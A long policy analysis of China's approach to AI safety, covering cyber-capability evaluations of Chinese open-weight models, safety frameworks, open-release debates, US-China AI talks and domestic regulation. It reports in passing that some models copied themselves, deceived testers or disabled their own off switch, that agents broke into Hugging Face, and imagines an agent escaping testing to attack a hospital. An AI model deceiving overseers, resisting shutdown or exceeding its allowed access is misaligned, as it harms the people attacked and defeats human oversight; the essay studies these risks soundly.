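Researchers usually measure a model's lag by finding the earliest leading model that performed equally well and comparing the release dates. Epoch AI, an American research institute, combines many tests into one capability index. It finds that the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind the best closed models since January 2026. Chinese companies make many of the strongest open-weight models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and Z.ai's GLM-5.1.

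The average gap was 8 points on Epoch's index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models more than eight months apart, so the gap looks somewhat larger when measured in points than in months.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked only at hacking, testing Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro in two ways. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. A data analyst could do the easiest, while the hardest eight would need someone with at least ten years' experience in cybersecurity. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best models released in February.

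The second test used simulated computer networks that a model had to attack without help. One of them, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and requires 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than a model that was seven months older and had not been among the best at hacking even when it was released.

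America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated V4-Pro on a broader set of benchmarks and put it about eight months behind.

| Who measured | Model | What they tested | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models since January 2026 | General capability | 4 months on average |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attacks | Just under 7 months |
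| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Several kinds of capability | About 8 months |

These estimates may still be too low. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares public and private benchmarks and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. One possible reason is that developers can tune a model for tests they have seen. According to the analysis, there is also reason to doubt the private results, because testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies whose versions may perform worse than the original.

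Chinese state media give a more favorable estimate of the gap. China Daily's *Chinese AI strengthening economic resilience* (2026) reports a widespread belief in the industry that the gap has largely closed, and argues that China's real strength is in applying AI across the economy. None of the measurements above supports that belief about the gap.

AISI warns against generalising from its results. It tested only hacking, and GLM-5.2 might be further behind or closer in other fields, such as biology. AISI found that the gap in hacking had narrowed from between six and ten months through most of 2025, while Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the general gap had widened slightly since October 2025. A lag of four months also does not mean that Chinese developers will match today's best American model in four months. Two closed models made unusually large advances in hacking in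 April 2026, and AISI did not claim to know when open models would repeat them.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, had not caught up with those advances. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, while GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the best American models reached 28.5. It took control of the target in none of the 41 tasks that involved attacking part of the Chrome browser, whereas the best American models did so in about 20. Yet it completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts. The simulated network has no defenders and does not penalize a model for setting off alarms, so this result suggests that Kimi K3 could break into a small, badly protected company but is little evidence of whether it could break into a bank.

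A country evidently does not need a national AGI programme to produce a model with dangerous skills. Programming is one of the most useful applications of AI, and a model that can find flaws for a programmer to fix can also find them for an attacker. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. A company might do this simply because its customers want secure software.

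Such a model need not take much computing power either. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 on Epoch's index. Epoch estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train it, less than a tenth of its admittedly speculative figure for GPT-5. The threshold in the FRONTIER Act, the bill before the US Congress, is about 17 times the estimate for Kimi K2.5, so a Chinese rule with the same threshold would not have covered the model.

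### Promises and tests

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments organised by a state-backed industry alliance. According to Zhang and colleagues, the companies promised to assess models before release and to keep testing them afterwards. The tests were to include "red teaming", in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and checks on whether the model does what its developers intend. In July 2025, five more companies signed an updated version, in which signatories are also asked to strengthen their assessment of misuse in "frontier fields".

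Zhang and colleagues read this addition as a possible reference to catastrophic misuse. But none of the promises they quote specifies a test result that would require a company to withhold a model. A developer could run the tests, find that its model was good at designing pathogens, release it anyway and still claim to have assessed it.

Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI first published their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025. It defines "yellow lines", which are early warnings, and "red lines", which are unacceptable outcomes. One red line is making it easier to acquire and spread harmful biological agents. A model that approaches a yellow line needs more protection and oversight. If it crosses a red line, the developer may have to restrict its release or even its further development.

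Under the framework, the danger a model poses depends on where people use it, who might cause harm with it and what it can do. The same hacking skill is less worrying in a model that a few security specialists use on an isolated computer than in one that anybody can connect to the internet.

Shanghai AI Lab has also published tests based on this framework. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) examines recent models for seven dangers, including deception, the ability to copy themselves, and help with biological and chemical weapons. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed even the yellow line for hacking. A few models trained to reason step by step crossed the yellow line for copying themselves or for deception.

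Thirteen months after the reassuring result on hacking, Z.ai delayed a model because it was too good at hacking. Shanghai AI Lab's updated *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) added harder hacking scenarios and examined how agents can go wrong as they expand their own memory and tools. It covered only five dangers, which did not include help with biological or chemical weapons.

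Shanghai AI Laboratory is a non-profit research organisation, so its red lines do not bind Alibaba or DeepSeek. DeepSeek has tested whether its models can hack and copy themselves, according to Zhang and colleagues. It did not publish the results, so outsiders cannot tell whether the tests were demanding or what DeepSeek would have done if a model had failed.

### How outsiders rate them

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, asks a panel of experts to grade AI companies twice a year. Its July 2026 *AI Safety Index* uses 37 indicators and evidence gathered up to 3 June. The table shows the three Chinese companies the index covers and three others for comparison.

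| Company | Score (maximum 4.3) | Overall grade | Safety frameworks | Risk assessment | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (US) | 2.66 | C+ | B- | C+ | B- |
| Z.ai (China) | 0.88 | D- | D- | F | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud (China) | 0.87 | D- | D- | F | C- |
| xAI (US) | 0.65 | F | D | D- | F |
| DeepSeek (China) | 0.47 | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral (France) | 0.33 | F | F | F | F |

None of the three Chinese companies had published its own safety framework. One reviewer dismissed the commitments that companies had signed as "generic". All three also failed the section on existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI far more advanced than today's. Meta, xAI and Mistral failed it too, and no company scored higher than D+.

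The Chinese companies got their best grades for current harms, where Z.ai and Alibaba beat Meta and xAI. This may be partly because Chinese law already requires them to check for everyday harms. The institute attributes their ratings on safety frameworks and governance largely to Chinese regulation, and calls it "complete passivity" to rely entirely on government guidance for highly advanced AI. The criticism is fair on catastrophic risk. If regulators do not require developers to test whether their models help with weapons, and developers wait to be told what to test, the testing may not happen.

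The grades partly measure openness, though. One indicator is whether a company answered the institute's survey, which DeepSeek and Alibaba did not. Other indicators include taking part in a reporting process run by the G7, which China does not belong to, and endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence. The institute acknowledges that it can't easily distinguish a company with poor precautions from one that discloses little. DeepSeek may have received no credit for its unpublished tests.

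All three companies' scores have fallen since the Future of Life Institute published its *AI Safety Index* (2025) in December. DeepSeek's fell most, from 1.02 to 0.47. The institute has since added indicators on safety incidents and military use, so the scores are not strictly comparable. Z.ai's new score also does not reflect its most notable precaution, which it took after the institute had finished collecting evidence. Moonshot was not among the nine companies rated.

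### The argument over open release

Officials have good reason to like open-weight models. A hospital can run one on its own computers, so patients' records never leave the building, and can adapt it to local medical terms without asking the developer. Nobody can withdraw or change the model without the hospital's consent. In June 2025, the industry ministry called for "high-level AI open-source communities" in its plans for manufacturing, and the State Council's AI Plus programme also supports open models.

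Low prices help too. AISI estimates that, at the developers' advertised prices, a long attempt at one of its network attacks would cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5. Such a difference would benefit a hospital that wanted an agent to schedule appointments, but also a criminal who wanted to attack hundreds of hospitals.

Chinese companies do not release all their models openly. Epoch lists Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through the company's own service. If Alibaba routinely kept its strongest models closed, it would have more control over misuse, but its customers would lose some of the advantages of open models that officials want to spread.

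Z.ai argues that open models help defenders. When it announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it also published a record of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, including parts of the Linux operating system. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* quotes the company's argument that an open world needs an "open shield" as well as open targets. Hugging Face, for example, used GLM-5.2 to investigate the July break-in.

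Critics worry about the consequences of making models available to everyone. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in his newsletter Import AI (2026) that the gap is shrinking between models a company can control and a "lawless" frontier of models that anyone can distribute. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with open ones, but AISI, which sells no models, also warns that publishing a model's weights permanently deprives a developer of most of its means of stopping misuse.

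Tse and colleagues accept much of this criticism, although Z.ai helped to write their framework. They describe how a skilled team could remove a model's safeguards and publish the altered version for unskilled people to download. Removing the safeguards is often easy. Some of the best methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge have failed after researchers trained the model on as few as ten unrelated examples. The largest models are harder to abuse because they need expensive computers, so Tse and colleagues expect the danger to come mainly from well-resourced attackers at first.

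They therefore want developers, before releasing an open model, to retrain a copy to be as harmful as possible and measure what that copy can do. Developers should also withhold an open model at a lower level of capability than they would a closed one. If the risk is tolerable only with precautions, the developer should release the model in stages or only to approved users. If the model crosses a red line, the developer should suspend the release.

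The most durable precaution they identify is leaving hazardous material out of the training data, which TC260 also recommends for weapons. Removing a model's safeguards cannot give it a skill it never learned. This approach is much less promising for hacking, because a model that had never learned how software fails would be a poor programmer, and Chinese developers sell programming tools.

Much of the disagreement is about what to compare an open model with. Tse and colleagues point out that an open model adds little risk if people can already get the same capabilities cheaply elsewhere. Since the best open models trail closed ones by several months, a developer can nearly always name an equally capable closed model. But an attacker does not really have the same capability yet if that closed model refuses to attack a hospital and its developer bans users who keep trying. An open model should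 therefore be compared with what an attacker can actually get a closed model to do, which is harder to measure than a benchmark score.

Z.ai attempted a compromise with its release of GLM-5.3. On 14 August, the company announced that it would delay releasing the weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability. It first gave access to selected security partners and added safeguards against malicious requests. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that, to his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. The precedent is significant, although Wagner is not entirely detached, since Concordia later wrote the framework with Z.ai.

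The delay was probably useful but very short. Z.ai set the length of the delay before the tests were complete, and it published the weights after two weeks of evaluation, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. American companies, by contrast, place lasting restrictions on access to their most capable hacking models. Attackers can remove the safeguards Z.ai added, so the main lasting benefit comes from any flaws that its partners found and software companies fixed in time. A hospital that installs updates once a month might still have been exposed when the weights came out.

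Moonshot was less cautious with Kimi K3. On 23 July, four days before Moonshot's planned deadline for publishing the weights, the British and American testers reported that the model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting cyberattacks. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot has since published the weights. Although Kimi K3 was well below the best American models, it was the strongest open model for hacking that the testers had measured, so it was an improvement for anyone who could not get an American model without its safeguards.

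Tse and colleagues exclude loss of control from the risks they examine because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. This seems too optimistic. Suppose a developer discovered that its model sometimes disabled its own off switch, as TC260 reports of some models. The developer could withdraw a closed model everywhere within hours, but with an open model it could only publish a warning and hope that every hospital and factory running a copy read it.

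## How does the emphasis on growth show in China's AI diplomacy?

Cheap open-weight models help China's diplomats as well as its companies, because many countries can't afford to build their own AI or don't want to depend on American suppliers. Beijing presents AI abroad, as it does at home, mostly as a source of growth that more people should share. It also says that people must keep control of AI, and in September 2026 it agreed to hold talks with the United States on AI's risks and benefits.

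### Access for developing countries

Xi set out China's position in the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. The initiative called for keeping AI under human control and opposed "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply of AI technology, a clear reference to American chip controls. In July 2024 the United Nations General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution, co-sponsored by more than 140 countries, on helping developing countries acquire AI skills and infrastructure.

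Premier Li Qiang announced the Global AI Governance Action Plan at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, three days after the Trump administration published its own AI Action Plan. The American plan presents AI as a race to win, whereas Li warned that a few countries and companies might keep the technology to themselves.

Most of the Chinese plan's 13 points are about spreading AI. They cover its use in industry, healthcare and farming, the data centres and electricity it needs, open-source software, and training for people in developing countries. One point deals mainly with safety, and proposes that countries grade AI systems by risk, test them and share information about threats. None of this is binding, and the plan doesn't set a capability level at which a developer should stop. The balance is similar in AI Plus, which has a long list of applications and a short section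 on security.

Li also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with its headquarters in Shanghai. Beijing intended it to promote cooperation on innovation, narrow the gap in access between rich and poor countries, and coordinate rules and standards. *Riding the wave of innovation*, a feature by Xiong (2026) for the state news agency Xinhua, reports that Xi announced the organisation's creation at the same conference a year later. Xiong calls it "a public good for improving global AI governance", a description broad enough to cover either inspecting laboratories or running training courses.

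How much the organisation can do about catastrophic risk depends on its members. Countries that import AI can teach each other how to test a diagnostic tool before buying it, but they can't slow a frontier laboratory in California. The organisation would need the United States for that, and the United States seems unlikely to join. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, wrote in September 2026 that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. The US government has also asked the G20, a group of large economies, not to govern AI.

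Chinese state media prefer to show what AI can do for ordinary people. Xiong describes durian farmers in Malaysia who use AI to predict how their fruit will grow, and a Chinese-backed port in Peru with automated cranes and driverless trucks. Beijing Review's *China's policy-industry synergy powers AI for inclusive growth* (2026), an article about the Shanghai conference, opens with a fruit grower near Wuhan who says a driverless delivery van has raised his income by at least 30 to 40 percent. The article also describes an AI assistant for village doctors, which more than 250,000 doctors in 811 Chinese counties and districts have used.

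These are promotional stories, and the number of doctors who use an assistant doesn't show whether their patients recover sooner. But the appeal is understandable for the government of a country with few doctors, which may see going without AI as a bigger danger than losing control of it.

Access also creates risks. The village doctors' assistant follows China's national treatment protocols. A clinic in Zambia would have to replace these with protocols suited to local diseases and drugs, and someone there would have to test the result. One useful measure of the new organisation will therefore be whether it trains as many people to inspect AI systems as to use them.

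### The road to the September summit

Talks between China and the United States have dealt more directly with severe risks. The two governments held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. That November, Xi and President Biden agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) reports that China had never said this before. Xi also criticised American export controls at the meeting, so AI risk and export controls were already linked.

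After Trump returned to office, Xi raised AI again at their meeting in South Korea in October 2025, listing it among possible areas for cooperation that included fighting money laundering and responding to infectious diseases. The Diplomat's *Trump, Xi Tackle Trade War in ‘Truly Great Meeting’* (2025) found it unclear how the White House had responded.

By the time Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, American officials were more interested. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries were discussing guardrails for the most powerful models. But he doubted they would be doing so if China were ahead, and he wanted to write American practices and values into the guardrails and "roll those out to the world", according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*.

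Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, published a hopeful assessment of the visit, crediting it with moving AI into a more pragmatic framework for talks. The specialists DigiChina consulted were less sure about the new channels for dialogue.

### Two accounts of one agreement

After Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026, each government published its own list of results. Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reprints the American list, a White House fact sheet. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its list as *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

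| | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Emergency contact | A channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for "AI incidents" |
| Terminology | The leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" | No such agreement listed |

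The sentences about the dialogue are otherwise almost identical, which suggests that negotiators agreed on the text and each side then chose its own name for the technology. Trump's preference is partly a matter of taste, since he told reporters that "artificial means it's fake", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

Beijing has a practical reason to keep the older term, "artificial intelligence". If it adopted the American name, it would have to explain why AI Plus, a programme of phone assistants and factory robots, was about superhuman intelligence. On 28 September, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun still called the talks an "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). The American name therefore doesn't show that the two governments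 have agreed to discuss AGI or anything beyond it.

Neither list names any risks. The Express Tribune reports that Bessent suggested future talks could cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. TC260's safety framework lists similar dangers, so the two sides have shared concerns to discuss. But the framework also lists American export controls as a risk, and a Chinese negotiator might well want to add them to the agenda.

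Guo also said that the United Nations should have a central role in AI governance, which is hard to reconcile with Kratsios's rejection of global governance. A two-country dialogue lets both governments put off that argument, since neither has to accept the other's preferred forum to take part.

### What counts as an incident?

The incident channel could be the summit's most useful result, but *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out that it isn't clear what kind of incident would justify using it or what each side would tell the other.

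Suppose an AI agent escapes during testing at a Chinese laboratory and breaks into the network of a hospital in Ohio. American investigators trace the attack to China and assume that government hackers are responsible. A quick call from Beijing could prevent retaliation and help the hospital shut the agent out. But the caller would have to admit the laboratory's failure and reveal something about what its model can do, and Americans who want tighter chip controls might cite the admission to argue for them. Without an agreed definition of which incidents must be reported, an official can decide that an embarrassing one is too small to report.

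Before the summit, American negotiators proposed alerts for AI incidents that count as national security threats, according to Stan. That would be a high bar. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the victim was a private company, so officials might have argued over whether the attack qualified. A lower bar would produce more calls, including some false alarms, but it would also give officials practice.

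The channel would at least give American officials a clearer contact than the China AI Safety and Development Association, which has no power over its members.

The Chinese foreign ministry also announced that the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". The memorandum could matter as much as the AI channel if an AI incident looked like a military attack.

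### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. He repeated that they would alert each other directly to serious incidents.

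China and the United States would find it hard to share some of what they know about testing AI models. China's chatbot assessments mostly check for banned or inaccurate answers, while American laboratories and officials have more experience of testing whether a model can hack or help with weapons. Those tests depend on knowing how to get the best performance out of a model, and detailed instructions for doing so would also help an attacker. The two countries could more easily exchange general methods, such as how many attempts a tester should give a model or how to isolate it from real networks.

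Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Xinhua gave a more general account, quoted in Rediff (2026), in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and "ensure that AI remains under human control".

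The two accounts are compatible, but Xi's words cover both civilian and military AI without specifying what control requires. Bessent discussed only military uses. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human involved.

The difference could be large in a war. A commander who orders 500 drones to attack an airfield has been involved in starting the operation, even if the drones then choose their own targets. The narrower wording would seem to allow this, while the broader wording might require a person to approve each target. China's military is developing unmanned combat forces, so it has an obvious reason to prefer the narrower wording, and American commanders may well prefer it too.

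The 2024 nuclear statement was more definite, because it concerned a single decision and China's official summary of that meeting repeated the point. After Shenzhen, TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government had publicly explained how the new understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. An exchange of views between presidents also can't replace detailed talks, in which officials would have to define a "major" operation and an "incident".

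### Growth at APEC

On the day he met Trump, Xi addressed the other APEC leaders. In the published remarks (Xi 2026, *Full text*), he calls the digital economy and AI "the engines of innovation-driven growth" and recommends "the broad application of AI" to upgrade industry. He doesn't mention any danger from AI. He also promised $20 million for APEC's practical cooperation and new institutions in fields including digital technology and cross-border data, but he didn't name AI safety as one of those fields.

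In a keynote speech to business leaders a day earlier, Xi described China as a "super-sized innovation testing ground", where companies try out and improve frontier technologies in real conditions before turning them into sources of growth (Xi 2026, *Full text*). His examples were robots in factories and on farms, self-driving vehicles and delivery drones. This approach suits machines whose accidents are usually local and easy to notice. If a delivery drone crashes, it may injure someone, but its maker can quickly ground the others. Testing in real conditions would be much riskier for a model that might help someone design a pathogen.

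The contrast between the APEC speeches and Xi's words to Trump is easy to exaggerate. APEC exists to promote trade and growth, so one would expect Xi to discuss AI in those terms there. In Shanghai in July, he had also called for human control of AI. DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?* reports that he repeated this at the White House in September and added that AI should serve "the well-being of the people". He evidently sees no conflict between human control and rapid adoption, and the two are compatible for most of the uses he described.

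### Would China accept a slower frontier?

In autumn 2026 some American developers called for slower development of the most capable models. Chinese officials responded in general terms. In mid-September Guo called for stronger safeguards, which could mean better tests or more secure laboratories and would not necessarily require slower training. Two weeks later he described dialogue with the United States as "an important pathway for global AI for good and for all".

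Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that "That is China's position also", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi's remarks at the White House don't confirm this, since he spoke of a responsibility to manage AI, which could require new measures. But he didn't publicly ask for a slowdown there. After the summit, Trump told reporters that America would not be "putting on brakes" and that "they want to stop our progress". CBS News' report doesn't make clear whether "they" meant the Chinese or Trump's critics at home.

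There are two plausible ways to interpret China's interests here, and both are inferences, since Chinese leaders haven't explained their reasoning in public.

A country that mainly wants AI in clinics and factories might lose little from a limit on building AGI. An international cap on training could, for example, be set at the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10^26 operations. Epoch AI's estimates imply that Moonshot could then use far more computing power than it did for Kimi K2.5, while OpenAI could use less than twice what it did for GPT-5. China might gain from such a cap, because its companies could catch up while American companies were held back.

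This reading leaves out the Chinese companies that say they want AGI, and a hedging government would not want to give up the option of AGI forever. It also assumes that China could comply without revealing much. To check for secret training of a larger model, inspectors would need to know where the advanced chips were and what they were being used for, and the chips' locations would also interest the American officials who restrict China's supply.

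Beijing could instead see limits as another way to hold China back. Its diplomats have opposed technology restrictions for years, and after the May summit CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) judged that Beijing wanted to prevent new export controls and gain time. American officials have given Beijing reason to be suspicious of their motives. Bessent said in May that the talks depended on America's lead, and in November that American laboratories needed to keep that lead to defend against dangerous Chinese models. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US government tightened its rules on Chinese companies' use of chips abroad.

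China's behaviour fits the second reading slightly better. If Beijing had been confident that a slowdown would help it, it could have endorsed the American developers' calls with little risk, since Trump was likely to refuse anyway. But its caution is weak evidence, because Xi also had tariffs and Taiwan to discuss in September and may not have wanted to embarrass his host.

The answer probably depends on the kind of limit. The table gives the likely advantages and drawbacks for a government that puts growth first but does not want to fall further behind.

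| Limit | Advantage for Beijing | Drawback for Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| A high cap on computing power for training | It would bind American laboratories first | Inspectors might have to enter Chinese data centres |
| A pause in all frontier training | The American lead would stop growing | China would still be behind |
| A cap on the number of advanced chips | It might slow the Americans' expansion | It would also slow AI's spread through hospitals and factories |
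| Shared testing methods and incident alerts | China could prevent some accidents without slowing adoption | It might have to reveal weaknesses |

Shared testing and incident alerts are the only limits in the table that the two governments have publicly agreed to or said they expect to discuss. They are also the easiest for Trump to accept, because they would not require American laboratories to stop training models.

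## Does the emphasis on growth explain China's safety policy?

China's binding AI rules mostly cover services for the public, while its guidance on catastrophic risk is voluntary. One explanation is that the government wants AI widely used in places such as clinics and car factories, so it avoids rules that would slow adoption. That is plausible, but the United States also has no binding federal rules on domestic training of frontier models, and China's AI Plus policy can't explain that. The lack of binding rules in China may therefore have causes other than its emphasis on growth.

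### What the drafters said

The most direct evidence comes from Zhou Hui, a legal scholar who helped draft AI Plus. In an interview on 8 September 2025, he said the drafters had agreed throughout that a lack of development would be the biggest safety risk. The plan fits this view. ChinaTalk points out that the plan's only item on AI safety comes at the very end, and that it calls for governance systems that tolerate trial and error.

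Zhou's sentence ended in Chinese with the negative of *anquan*, which can mean either safety or security, so he could equally have meant that failing to develop is the greatest insecurity. A country that depends on foreign chips is insecure in that sense, even if its hospitals have never had an accident with AI. His remark is good evidence that the drafters put development first, but much weaker evidence that they had weighed development against the risk of losing control of an AI.

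The phrase also predates the State Council's AI Plus Opinions. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) reports that it is common in Party circles, and that the law professor Zhang Linghan used a version of it in the title of her analysis of the 2023 generative AI rules, two years before the Opinions were published. Because it is a stock phrase, it is weaker evidence of officials' reasoning than an argument in their own words would be.

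Zhou doesn't seem to think that growth depends on having few rules. In December 2025 he called a sound legal framework a "safety valve" for AI's development and warned that without one, AI's potential could become a risk, according to People's Daily's *Legal tools essential for AI regulation* (2026).

### How the 2023 rules changed

The generative AI measures are better evidence because the Cyberspace Administration published a draft before the final text. It opened the draft for comment on 11 April 2023 and adopted the final version on 10 July, according to Digital Policy Alert. The table compares the main duties in the two versions.

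| Subject | April draft | July final text |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of answers | Generated content must be true and accurate | Providers must take effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable |
| Training data | Providers must guarantee that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take effective measures to improve these qualities |
| Security assessment | Before any service opens to the public | Only for services that could influence opinion or mobilise people |
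| Research and internal use | No explicit exemption | Explicitly exempt |
| Users' identity | Users must give their real identity | No such clause |
| Over-reliance and addiction | Providers must guard against it in all users | Providers must guard against it in minors |
| Unacceptable output | Providers must prevent a repeat within three months, for example by retraining | Providers must act promptly, correct the model and report illegal content, with no fixed deadline |
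| Fines where no other law sets a penalty | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan in serious cases | None |
| Lawful sources of training data | Required | Required |
| Banned political content | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Singer and Sheehan describe unprecedented pushback against the draft. Chinese scholars held roundtables and published suggestions for softening particular clauses. Baidu, which had released its Ernie Bot to invited users a month before the draft, quietly lobbied for similar changes. On 28 April, while comments were still open, the Politburo told officials to attach importance to general AI, which probably discouraged the regulator from being strict.

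Some of these changes would probably have happened without any concern for growth. No company could guarantee that everything its chatbot wrote was true, so a competent regulator would have dropped that requirement anyway. Dropping the identity clause also changed less than it seems to, since the rules on deepfakes already required many of the same services to verify their users' identities.

Dropping the fines and narrowing the security assessment are stronger evidence that regulators wanted to help companies. Both rules were workable, since a company can pay a fine of 100,000 yuan and submit an assessment.

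China kept its ban on political content. Filtering such content is expensive, and training a chatbot to avoid subversion is extra work that customers didn't ask for. If growth had been the overriding concern, this requirement would have been an obvious one to relax.

### The AI law that has not arrived

The State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 listed a draft AI law among the items ministries were preparing for the legislature. The 2025 plan omitted it and included only a commitment to "advance legislation for the sound development of AI" (Geopolitechs, 2025). Trivium China's *Still no timeline for an AI Law* (2025) concluded that the law had not become a higher priority for the government.

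Singer and Sheehan attribute the delay to the same push for development that softened the 2023 measures. Zhang Linghan disagrees that the new wording made the law less urgent. She argues that the government wants a whole system of laws on data, algorithms and applications, and that bills often disappear from these annual plans before they pass. The rules on protecting children online, for example, went in and out of the plans several times before the government adopted them.

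Her examples show that a missing entry doesn't prove that Beijing has abandoned a law. But they come from bills that eventually passed, so they don't help estimate how many others never did.

In March 2026, the legislature's Standing Committee promised only to strengthen research on AI legislation, according to CGTN (2026). In May, the preface to the State Council's legislative plan for the year called for faster "comprehensive legislation" on AI, as China IP Law Update's *China State Council's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026) reports. But the plan lists 14 draft laws for submission and 28 more in preparation, and none of them are on AI.

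The planning commission, the NDRC, returned to the subject in November, when its official Wang Ruomeng promised faster legislation and safety standards for AI's whole life cycle, from development to use, according to Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn*, a Vietnamese news report. Wang also wanted developers to disclose safety risks, incidents and flaws. To make this easier for companies, he offered transition periods and "sandboxes", where they can try out products under lighter rules.

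An AI law would not necessarily slow growth. In 2025 Quan Heng and other delegates to the National People's Congress proposed one that would increase funding for research and help recruit specialists. It would also sort AI applications into four levels of risk, much as the European Union does. A law like this could give companies more certainty about what they may sell. China's lack of an AI law is therefore weaker evidence than the changes of 2023 that the emphasis on growth explains its safety policy.

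### Rival explanations

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Growth comes first | Officials remove or soften rules that slow adoption, especially when the economy is weak |
| The Party wants to control information | The strictest duties apply to services that reach the public, and political content rules survive any loosening |
| Officials doubt that AGI is near | Few binding rules on loss of control, until officials change their minds |
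| Ministries are divided and prefer small steps | Many narrow rules from different agencies, and slow progress on a single law |
| Officials learn from abroad | New rules and guidance follow foreign laws, research and accidents |

The desire to control information fits China's first AI rules well. Singer and Sheehan write that recommendation algorithms worried the Party because they could replace officially approved top stories with whatever each user liked. The same motive may explain why regulators could later relax slightly about chatbots, since a chatbot's forbidden answer about Tiananmen reaches one person, whereas a social media post can reach millions.

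The main evidence that doubt about AGI explains China's safety policy is Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke's report that most influential policy advisers doubt current methods will be enough to reach it. An official who agreed with these advisers would have little reason to push for a law against rogue AI. This explanation is hard to test, though, because senior leaders have not published their forecasts of AGI.

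Many people in China defend regulating in small steps. Southern People Weekly's *Legislative Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Requires an Iterative Approach* (2026) presents the view of Yao Xu of Fudan University that AI law should move "fast in small steps". Yan Jun, a judge at the Beijing Internet Court, told People's Daily that perfect rules are unrealistic early in a technology's life and that trying to write them might stifle the technology. A regulator could hold this view about any new technology, even one the government didn't expect to raise productivity.

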